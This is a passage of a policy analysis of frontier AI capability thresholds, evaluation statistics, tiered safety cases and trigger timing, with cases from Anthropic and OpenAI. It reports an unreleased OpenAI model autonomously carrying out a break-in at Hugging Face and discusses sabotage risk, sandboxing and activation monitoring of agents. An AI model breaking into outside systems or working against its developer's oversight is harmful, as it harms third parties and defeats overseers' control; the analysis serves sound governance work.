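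The formula applies only to independent attempts, but companies often report other kinds of counts. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, giving the model up to 30 attempts at each. In one report, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can go straight into the formula. For example, if a model makes 30 attempts at each of ten tasks and all the attempts at a task tend to fail together, 300 failures may give little more evidence than ten independent failures, in which case the upper bound is closer to 26% than 1%.

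Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can support claims about common harms but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. More skilled testers can make up much of the difference. Suppose a red team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt by that team provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts would provide that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that a developer with money for either more prompts or more skilled testers should usually choose the testers.

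Dangerous tasks often have many steps, which complicates the statistics. Evaluators may split a task into milestones and start the model at the beginning of each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models this way on a four-milestone task, and both failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The researchers put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts a model could make before those 40 failures no longer give 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is below 1%. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only ten if the model keeps its progress after a failure.

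The difference arises because the 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 9% per milestone. Four successes in a row are very unlikely at that rate, but four scattered successes are not if the model can save its work, as many real agents can. Even the smaller figure assumes that the model never does better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this.

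### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job. Under version 2.2, the company could rule out that threshold by showing that a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 had passed most such tests. The newsletter *The Memo* (2026) quotes the system card's statement that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so that they no longer helped to rule out a dangerous degree of autonomy.

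Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The respondents, who were judging their employer's product, estimated that the model had raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These estimates don't measure whether the model could replace a junior colleague, but their spread shows how hard it was for people who used the model to agree on what it could do.

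In its announcement of 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. In it, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible".

This made it easier to decide whether a report was due. Staff no longer had to judge whether the model could do a researcher's job, only whether it clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and comparing two models on the same tests is much easier than measuring either against a written description. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a correction to the scope, from "all future models" to "all future frontier models", to match the original promise. Without the word "frontier", the reporting duty might also have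 covered smaller models released for their speed or price.

METR reviewed the version of the sabotage report it received on 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, according to its note on the two reviews (2026). In the March review, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That public use was reasonable evidence in March, but it had not yet happened when Anthropic decided to release the model.

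In the first part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi accepted the decision to release but wrote that "the system for that has broken down", because the formal tests no longer settled much and staff were relying on overall impressions. The criticism is fair, though wrongly placing the model below the threshold would have changed little in this case. Crossing it would have required only an affirmative case and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place, and the sabotage report covered much of what an affirmative case would. It would be more worrying if a company relied on the same kind of staff survey when crossing the threshold would delay a release.

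### When a developer can't rule a crossing out

OpenAI has several times acted without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first of its models at that level. On 7 August, after several days of internal tests and expert advice, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

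A company can say it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold without accepting every duty that a crossing triggers. The steps OpenAI announced on 7 August were narrower than the halt to development that its framework requires at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not settle whether a model that might be Critical should be treated as Critical. Anthropic had already answered that question in version 2.2 of its policy, where it promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

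But Anthropic's rule still depended on a judgment about how much doubt was acceptable. Although its leaders found it difficult to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, they did rule it out, so they never applied the clause about uncertainty. Neither company set a minimum confidence level in advance, such as 95%, for finding that a model was below the threshold.

### The dispute over the word Critical

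In July 2026, experts disputed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, had already reached Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a match for the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

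A model can meet OpenAI's definition in two ways. It can find and build working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Johnson acknowledged that the first was open to argument, since OpenAI might require more severe exploits, such as those that give control of an operating system's core. The word "many" is a further obstacle, because a single break-in can't show what a model would do across many systems.

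The critics' case is stronger under the second definition, because one successful operation could satisfy it. Whether the break-in did depends on whether the attack was novel and whether the targets counted as hardened. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions but said it would publish a technical report after its review. In August it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and that Astra had not been involved in the break-in. It did not say in that announcement how it classified the unreleased model that was involved.

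A similar dispute in February concerned a condition within the High level. Critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which this model had not shown. This was a second decision that a model was below a threshold, and few people outside the company had known that this threshold existed. After the July break-in, in which the models reportedly worked independently for days, Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

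Both disputes were partly about the facts of the model and partly about what the threshold's wording meant. Outsiders can judge the wording without access to confidential test results, and companies could settle much of that disagreement in advance by publishing examples of what would and would not count. Examples would also make it easier to learn from incidents. An incident can be stronger evidence than a clean test, because an uncontrolled success shows that a model can do something, however many evaluations it failed.

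### Three ways to check a negative finding

Outside review of determinations is the most direct remedy. A reviewer with no stake in the release can ask whether the tasks were fair, whether the testers tried hard enough and whether a survey should decide the matter. Goemans and colleagues recommend outside validation of the tasks and independent review of the records of individual test runs. Such review causes delay, requires access to confidential material and, above all, takes up reviewers' time. If every negative finding were reviewed as thoroughly as a safety case, there would be little reason left to have a trigger.

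Reviewers can save time by checking only models close to a threshold, or a random sample that the developer can't predict. They can also review the tests before the results exist. The same tasks and elicitation plan may work for several successive models, and the developer will find it harder to choose tasks the model fails if someone else has to approve them first. These measures help little if the review arrives after release, as METR's March review did, except as a warning for the next model.

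Treating an uncertain result as crossing the threshold saves reviewers time when they decide, because they don't have to settle what the result means. It also gives the developer a reason to test well, since better evidence is the only way to avoid the heavier duties. But when nobody can show that a harmless model is below the threshold, its users face tighter restrictions and the model needs a safety case. Those users include the security staff whom OpenAI wants its cyber models to help. In the earlier calculation, lowering the trigger let through about a quarter fewer dangerous models but required about two-thirds more safety cases.

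For this to work, the policy has to say how much doubt counts. A company might declare that a model has crossed unless its tests exclude a success rate above 1%, which would require about 300 independent attempts at each kind of task with no successes. That rule is clear, but it covers only the uncertainty from too few trials. Somebody still has to judge whether the tasks are realistic and whether a better scaffold remains undiscovered. If every frontier model is in doubt, as Anthropic's experience suggests may soon be the case for automated research, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

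The third option is to require a short written case for every negative finding. It could state the most likely routes to harm, the tests and why they fit, how hard the testers tried, how many attempts were independent, and what new tool or discovery would invalidate the finding. It should also give the strongest reason to think the finding is wrong. Anthropic's Capability Reports under version 2.2 were fuller cases of this kind, and the company promised to publish summaries of them when it deployed a model.

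If a short case took a tenth of the work of a full one, covering the 14.6 cleared models would add work equal to about 1.5 full cases a year. Staff might copy the last document and change the model's name, the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues describe. A short case also stops nothing by itself. But it takes the least work of the three remedies, and the others depend on it. Reviewers need a written argument to examine, and a company can't apply a rule about doubt unless somebody has recorded how much doubt there was. It would make sense to require a short case for every frontier model, and to reserve outside review for models where the people who wrote the case admit that the answer is close.

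## One trigger or several tiers of assurance

A policy that asks for a short case below the threshold and a full safety case above it already has two tiers. In a binary design, developers write nothing until a model crosses the threshold, and then must make the whole argument at once. In a tiered design, they make a modest argument early, and the standard rises as their models become more dangerous. Chemical regulators and makers of electronic safety equipment have used tiers for more than two decades. Anthropic introduced a tiered system for AI in 2023 and removed most of it in 2026.

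### What can rise from step to step

The most obvious thing to vary between tiers is the rigour of the argument. At the lowest tier, a few pages explaining why the model can't cause the harm may be enough. At higher tiers, the developer might have to cover every plausible route to harm, answer a written dissent and estimate the remaining risk. The reviewers can also be more independent, from a colleague on another team to an outside organisation to a regulator that can refuse approval.

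Higher tiers can also require more confidence, for example by raising the number of independent attempts without a success from 30 to 300 and then 3,000. They can restrict more activities too, starting with release and then adding internal use and further training.

Higher tiers can raise some of these and leave the others unchanged. OpenAI asks for the same two reports at High and at Critical, and the main difference is what must wait for them. The FRONTIER Act changes the reviewer, and would require only the largest developers to have an outside body judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

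A three-step ladder for AI might look like this. The entry conditions and numbers are only illustrations.

| Step | Which models | What the developer argues | Who reviews it | Attempts without a success | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every frontier model | The model lacks the abilities that serious harm would require | A separate team inside the company | 30 at each key task | Release, until the case is on file |
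| 2 | Models the developer can't show to be below the threshold for helping novices make weapons | Safeguards stop novices from getting dangerous help | An outside organisation with access to the evidence | 300 at getting round the safeguards | General release |
| 3 | Models that could replace scarce weapons experts or sabotage the company's oversight | Safeguards hold against well-resourced attackers, insiders and the model itself | A regulator, which has to accept the case | 3,000, plus an estimate of the remaining risk | Internal use and further training |

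Every frontier model starts on step 1, so developers only have to decide whether a model belongs on step 2 or step 3. On step 2, doubt counts against the developer, so if it tests a model poorly, the model moves up a step.

### Chemical sites and the summation rule

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, assigns sites to tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Britain's version, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH, came into force in June 2015, according to *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a summary from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Each category of substance has two limits. For the most acutely toxic category, the British limits are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper tier.

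A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities and write a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out its aims, the responsibilities of its managers and its commitment to improve. It must review the policy at least every five years but has to send it to the authorities only where national law requires it. An upper-tier operator must also demonstrate in a safety report that it has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures against them, and allowed for safety in the design and maintenance of the plant. The authorities examine the report and tell the operator their conclusions. Upper-tier sites also need emergency plans. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years.

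Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. Governments must prohibit the use of any site in either tier whose measures are seriously deficient. The lower tier therefore has less paperwork and scrutiny but the same standard of safety. A developer whose model is below a capability threshold usually does not have to give anyone comparable proof.

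The European Parliament and Council also dealt with sites that hold many substances, each in a quantity below its limit. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by the limit for that substance (Q) and adds up the fractions. The site enters the tier if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1.

Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of the most acutely toxic category, whose lower-tier limit is 5 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of the next category, whose limit is 50. Neither stock reaches its limit, but the fractions add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier. The upper-tier limits are 20 and 200 tonnes, so the fractions for that tier add up to 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275. The site would need about 3.6 times as much of both substances to reach the upper tier.

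Operators do this sum separately for health hazards, for physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and for environmental hazards. A site at 0.6 for health and 0.5 for fire is therefore outside the regime.

Capability thresholds for AI have no equivalent of this rule. A model that is partway to a cyberattack threshold and partway to an autonomy threshold crosses neither, even though the two abilities may be more dangerous together. But adding fractions would require a scale on which 0.6 means the same thing for both abilities, and no such scale exists. It makes more sense for a policy to name the combinations that matter, as OpenAI did when it required certain safeguards for models with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy.

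Seveso III also counts substances that a process could foreseeably generate if it ran out of control, so a site storing less than the limit may still come into scope, according to HSE's *FAQs by Regulation*. In AI, a safety margin serves the same purpose by accounting for abilities that better tools or further training could foreseeably add to a model.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each allows a tenth of the failure rate of the level below.

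Engineers choose the level by working backwards from how often an accident would be tolerable. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst only once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system must then fail no more than once in 500 times it is needed, which puts it at SIL 2. The table gives the limits for equipment that rarely has to act. The third column applies the earlier rule for runs of failures to the highest failure rate allowed at each level.

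| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Trials without a failure to show this at 95% confidence | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 | Another person or department, depending on the system |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Another department or organisation, depending on the system |
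| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Another organisation |

For equipment that works continuously, the standard limits the failure rate per hour, which must be below one in 100 million at SIL 4. Showing this by testing alone would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure. Engineers can often calculate hardware failure rates from records of how components wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, for which there are no such records. The standard therefore recommends stricter software development methods at higher levels, including mathematical proof at SIL 4. For software, the level then reflects how carefully people built it more than how often it fails.

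An AI ladder could tie independence to the level of risk, as SILs do. SILs' failure-rate targets are harder to borrow because nobody can calculate a model's failure rate from its parts. The rigorous methods SILs call for are also of limited help, since a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from its data and training, not from code that an engineer can check line by line.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

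Anthropic's tiers were groups of safeguards. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, every model had to meet at least ASL-2, whose security standard was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security to protect against theft by states. Security and deployment had separate standards, so a threshold could raise one without the other. For example, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job raised only the security standard.

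Anthropic said that this made its approach proportional, with the strictest safeguards for the models that posed the greatest risk and more flexibility for the rest. But it defined only the lower levels in detail. In February 2026 it explained that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to develop them once it better understood what more capable models would involve. In version 2.2 it expected a model that could substantially help state weapons programmes to need ASL-4, and promised details in a future update.

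In March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it was developing models at the level below. According to the changelog in its current policy, it did so because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Two months later, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models without having defined the next level.

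Anthropic never supplied the details. It removed the escalating levels in version 3.0 because it had found listing controls for future models "overly rigid", though it still uses the labels for its present safeguards. According to GovAI, the old policy addressed two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one specifies safeguards only for the next level. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

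Rigidity is a good reason not to list controls years in advance, but a weaker reason to give up tiers. Anthropic has kept some tiers in its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends similar measures in the arguments about novices and expert weapons teams, but with a higher standard for expert teams.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding requirements. It had not added any by November, when it declared that it had met the automated research threshold. The roadmap it published in February includes a goal to propose a "regulatory ladder" of government policies that scale with risk.

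### OpenAI's two levels and the FRONTIER Act's tiers

OpenAI's Critical level also lacked a full list of safeguards, but it had a default, which was a promise to halt development. A level that specifies neither safeguards nor a default gives a developer nothing to comply with. However, OpenAI's default didn't settle doubtful cases such as Astra's, and a useful default has to cover those too.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on the developer's revenue and spending. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Scott Franklin, who said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill would spare startups. Size thresholds like these are easy to check but ignore what a particular model can do, so a large company would face the same outside assessment however dangerous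 its latest model was. They are acceptable for deciding who pays for an annual audit, but not for deciding how strong a safety argument has to be.

### Proportionality and early practice

The main argument for several tiers is that they match effort to danger. The earlier calculation gives an idea of how much a lower tier might help. With a single trigger, developers write 5.4 full safety cases a year and 0.38 dangerous models get through. Suppose they also write a short case, with a tenth of the work of a full one, for each of the 14.6 models that the trigger clears. If these short cases expose half of the dangerous models that the trigger missed, and those models then go to full review, the number of dangerous models that get through falls to 0.29.

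Lowering the trigger has the same effect in the calculation but requires 9.1 full cases, while the total with the short cases is equivalent to about 7 full cases. The advantage disappears if the short cases also lead to full review for more than about 15% of the harmless cleared models.

Several tiers of assurance also give companies and reviewers practice before a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic's own account of its experience with ASL-3 supports this. The company says the requirement pushed it to develop better classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), and that its May 2025 Safeguards Report was useful enough to build its later Risk Reports on.

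Practice at one level may not carry over to the next, though, because ASL-3 dealt with attackers of modest means and the higher levels dealt with states. Anthropic cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The time between tiers also limits how much anyone can learn. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months. That is long enough to write several safety cases at the lower level, but a short time to build a review system and find out whether the reviewers' judgements were right.

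### More lines to dispute and false precision

Each additional capability threshold gives a developer and its critics another place to disagree. Suppose tests can place a model on a 100-point scale to within 5 points either way. A single threshold then has a 10-point band around it in which nobody can be sure whether a model has crossed. Three thresholds have 30 points of uncertainty in total, so if models are spread evenly along the scale, three times as many will be in dispute.

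Each dispute matters less, however, if the requirements rise gradually. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing. Smaller steps would weaken that incentive. Several tiers would probably produce more disputes than a single trigger, but that is worth accepting if someone can settle them quickly.

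Determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold may take a long time. In biology, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests that are quick to run. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a company can't determine whether a model has crossed one threshold before its next model is ready, adding two more thresholds will mostly add questions it can't answer. Treating uncertain cases as crossings would resolve these questions, but it would also put most models in the top tier and leave the middle tiers almost empty.

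Numbered levels can also seem more precise than they are. A shutdown system rated SIL 2 has a target failure rate, but ASL-3 doesn't specify one. The sample ladder above has a similar weakness, because even 3,000 failed attempts provide little evidence about an attack that nobody thought of.

### When each design works better

Tiers work best when there are many different things to sort, as with chemical sites. Countries reported 11,776 sites under Seveso III in 2018, according to the European Commission, and examining a full safety report for each would take a lot of inspectors' time. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If reviewers see 5.4 full safety cases a year and divide them among three tiers, each tier gets fewer than two on average, which is hardly enough to establish what a good case looks like.

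A tiered system also needs a measure that can distinguish neighbouring tiers, and harm that grows gradually between them. Tonnes of a toxic gas meet both conditions reasonably well. A model that supplies the one missing step in making a pandemic weapon does not, because the worst outcome becomes possible as soon as the model has that ability. For such a danger, a single threshold with a wide safety margin and a demanding safety case above it is better than several tiers, since a middle tier would let the developer proceed on a weaker argument when the full harm was already possible.

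Gradual steps work better for dangers that grow with use, such as sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on more each month. The safety argument can at first rely on what the models can't do, as Anthropic recommends, and the reviewers can become more independent as the company gives its systems more access. Access is also easier to observe than ability, so the company and its reviewers would have less to argue about. Whichever design a policy uses, its top level should state the claim that the developer has to prove and forbid the next stage of development until the developer has proved it, even if nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough.

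## When the argument is due and what applies until it is finished

A rule that forbids the next stage of development has to specify the stage. A frontier model first learns from a vast amount of text, in pre-training. The developer then improves it with reinforcement learning, lets its own staff use it, and finally releases it. A policy can require the safety argument before any of these stages. It also has to specify what the developer may do with a model that has crossed a threshold while staff are still writing the argument, which can take months.

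### Which step should wait

The argument should be due before the harm becomes possible, which happens at different times for different dangers. Members of the public can't get a model's help with a weapon until the developer releases it, so requiring the argument before release is early enough for that danger. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. A model that might sabotage its developer's work or attack other systems can do so once it has tools and network access, which often happens during reinforcement learning or testing. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing, so requiring the argument before release could not have stopped it.

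Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company needed to meet only the security standard to train another model as capable as one that had already crossed a threshold. It didn't need the safeguards against misuse by customers, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't use or steal. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also treated the two decisions separately, with one threshold for deployment and another for further training. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed this approach.

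Legal compliance documents can be narrower. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements. The framework covers models the company has released, and it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

The drawback of an early gate is that the developer has less evidence. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so the argument has to rely on forecasts from earlier models and on facts about the company, such as how well it protects its weights. Before reinforcement learning continues, the developer can test a partly trained version, known as a checkpoint. It can test the finished model only at the gate before release.

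It therefore makes sense to write a separate argument for each step, covering the extra access the step gives the model. OpenAI described something like this in November. During research, OpenAI depends mostly on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no live internet access, because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well. Once staff and then customers start using the model, its alignment and the controls on the surrounding system matter more.

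### What may continue in the meantime

The strictest option is to halt whatever the gate covers. If that includes training, the halt also stops the capability from growing while staff write the argument. A developer can instead keep working on the model but limit who may use it, for example to a few vetted testers. Limiting access works well against misuse but less well against sabotage by the model itself, which trustworthy users do little to prevent.

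Other options allow release to go ahead. The developer can apply the next tier's safeguards provisionally, or file an interim report and complete it later. It can also carry on as before, but this is defensible only if the threshold is far enough below the dangerous level that the developer can finish the argument before the model could cause harm.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out a sequence of steps for when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but provided the same level of assurance. For a released model, these might mean blocking some answers, passing requests in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or making the automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, Anthropic might move the weights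 to a purpose-built isolated network.

If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold or, if the problem was security, to delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely. To enforce its limit on further training, it would compare any model in pre-training with the one that had crossed the threshold. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less further training than usual before the next round of tests.

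A quick interim measure can give the same assurance as the full standard by blocking more than necessary. For example, a filter that blocks every detailed question about viruses is easy to build and hard to get around, but it also blocks legitimate questions from doctors and students. The full standard takes longer partly because it has to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic told its staff to choose, among measures that were safe enough, the one that changed customers' experience least. The clause's main weakness was that it required Anthropic to act "promptly" but set no deadline, so interim measures could have stayed in place indefinitely.

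Anthropic had faced a possible threshold crossing in February 2025, before that version took effect. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release, even though competitors were about to release their own models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of further tests, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

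Three months later, after more testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping novices make weapons, but had not established that it had. This doubt no longer held up the release. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional measure while it continued to study the model's abilities. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

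This worked because the safeguards were ready. Infobae reports that Anthropic had expected to reach ASL-3 soon and had already begun strengthening its protections. A company can't provisionally apply the next tier if it hasn't decided what that tier requires, as Anthropic hasn't for ASL-4.

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice may send its Model Report up to 15 business days after releasing a model, provided that the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and that it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and describe any material changes in the risks, but the AI Office may not receive most of the evidence until three weeks after release. The company must still have judged the risks acceptable before release. Unlike Anthropic's clause, the rule has a deadline, and the AI Office, rather than the company,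 decides whether the delay is justified.

### How early the trigger must fire

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's November proposal would make the argument due when a model is *about to* pass a capability threshold. A developer can't know in advance exactly when a model will cross the threshold and tests only from time to time, so the trigger has to fire well before the model reaches the level of concern.

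Suppose a measure of a dangerous ability doubles every 4 months. The developer tests its models every 6 months and takes 2 months to write a safety argument. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold just after a test, and the developer detects this 6 months later and finishes the argument 2 months after that. The measure doubles twice in those 8 months, a fourfold increase. For the argument to be ready by the time the measure reaches the level of concern L, the threshold must be set no higher than L/4.

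More generally, if the ability doubles every D months, tests are I months apart and the argument takes A months, the trigger has to fire at

L ÷ 2^((I + A)/D).

On average, a model would cross the threshold halfway between two tests. The delay would then be 5 months and the growth about 2.4-fold, but a safety margin has to cover the worst case. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Months of growth after the crossing | Growth | Where the trigger must fire |
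|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 times | 25% of the level of concern |
| Argument takes 1 month | 7 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| Tests every 3 months | 5 | 2.4 times | 42% |
| Training halts as soon as a test shows a crossing | 6 | 2.8 times | 35% |
| A 4-month outside assessment follows the argument | 12 | 8 times | 12.5% |
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 8 | 2.2 times | 45% |
| Ability doubles every 2 months | 8 | 16 times | 6% |

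Shortening the interval between tests by a month helps exactly as much as finishing the safety case a month sooner, and there is more room to shorten the interval because it is longer than the writing time. However, testing more often can make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule.

A halt also helps here, because the ability doesn't grow while staff write the argument. The trigger can then sit at 35% of the level of concern instead of 25%, so fewer harmless models would set it off. A strict rule about what happens after a crossing and an early trigger can therefore partly replace each other.

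Outside review makes the delay much longer. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first assessments cover models in training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's assessment doesn't check any one threshold, but if a policy required a four-month review after every crossing and the developer kept training in the meantime, the trigger would have to be set at an eighth of the level of concern.

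Companies can also schedule tests by growth in effective compute. The first version of OpenAI's framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework called for them after a fourfold increase or six months, whichever came first. If effective compute doubled every four months, a fourfold increase would take eight months, so the six-month limit would apply. Anthropic allowed about a month for testing and a decision, which would extend the worst case to nine months and 4.8-fold growth.

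The calculation depends on having a single number that measures the danger. Few capability thresholds have one; nobody knows, for example, what a quarter of the ability to help a novice make a weapon would be. The closest substitute is an easier task that a model would master earlier, like the two-to-eight-hour software tasks that Anthropic used to rule out AI R&D-4. If a junior researcher's job mostly involved week-long tasks of about 40 hours, a quarter of that would be 10 hours, so a checkpoint at 8 hours would leave just enough margin.

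It also assumes that the tests are accurate and that the ability stops improving once the developer stops training. Neither is certain. Writing about OpenAI's first framework, thezvi argued that no evaluator can bring out a model's abilities as fully as people on the internet will after release, so thresholds have to allow for what others will discover. Anthropic's margin was meant to cover the possibility of someone stealing a model, or fine-tuning it through Anthropic's service, in the months after a test.

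The assumption of steady growth is the weakest. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It concludes that some other ability might change the risk over a threefold increase or less, too quickly for Anthropic's tests, run at every fourfold increase, to catch. If effective compute doubles every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold between tests six months apart. Such an ability could be almost absent at one test and nearly complete at the next, and a trigger set at a quarter of the level of concern would give little or no warning.

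Growth may also speed up. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress, as Anthropic says it now expects, the doubling time would fall from four months to two. The ability would grow sixteenfold in eight months, and a trigger that was early enough a year before would come far too late. A fixed margin would not be enough for long. A developer can recalculate the margin at each round of tests, or make sure that large training runs can't continue while a result is in doubt.

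### Astra, from August to September 2026

OpenAI faced such a doubt when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, besides the controls described earlier, it promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and to give outside testers recommended security controls.

Some restrictions were already in place because of the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then considered each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

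By 18 August, some Astra training and tests had met the new requirements, but many workloads were still pending, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

As an interim measure, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. Classifiers examined the model's internal activity at each step of its output and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety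 rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

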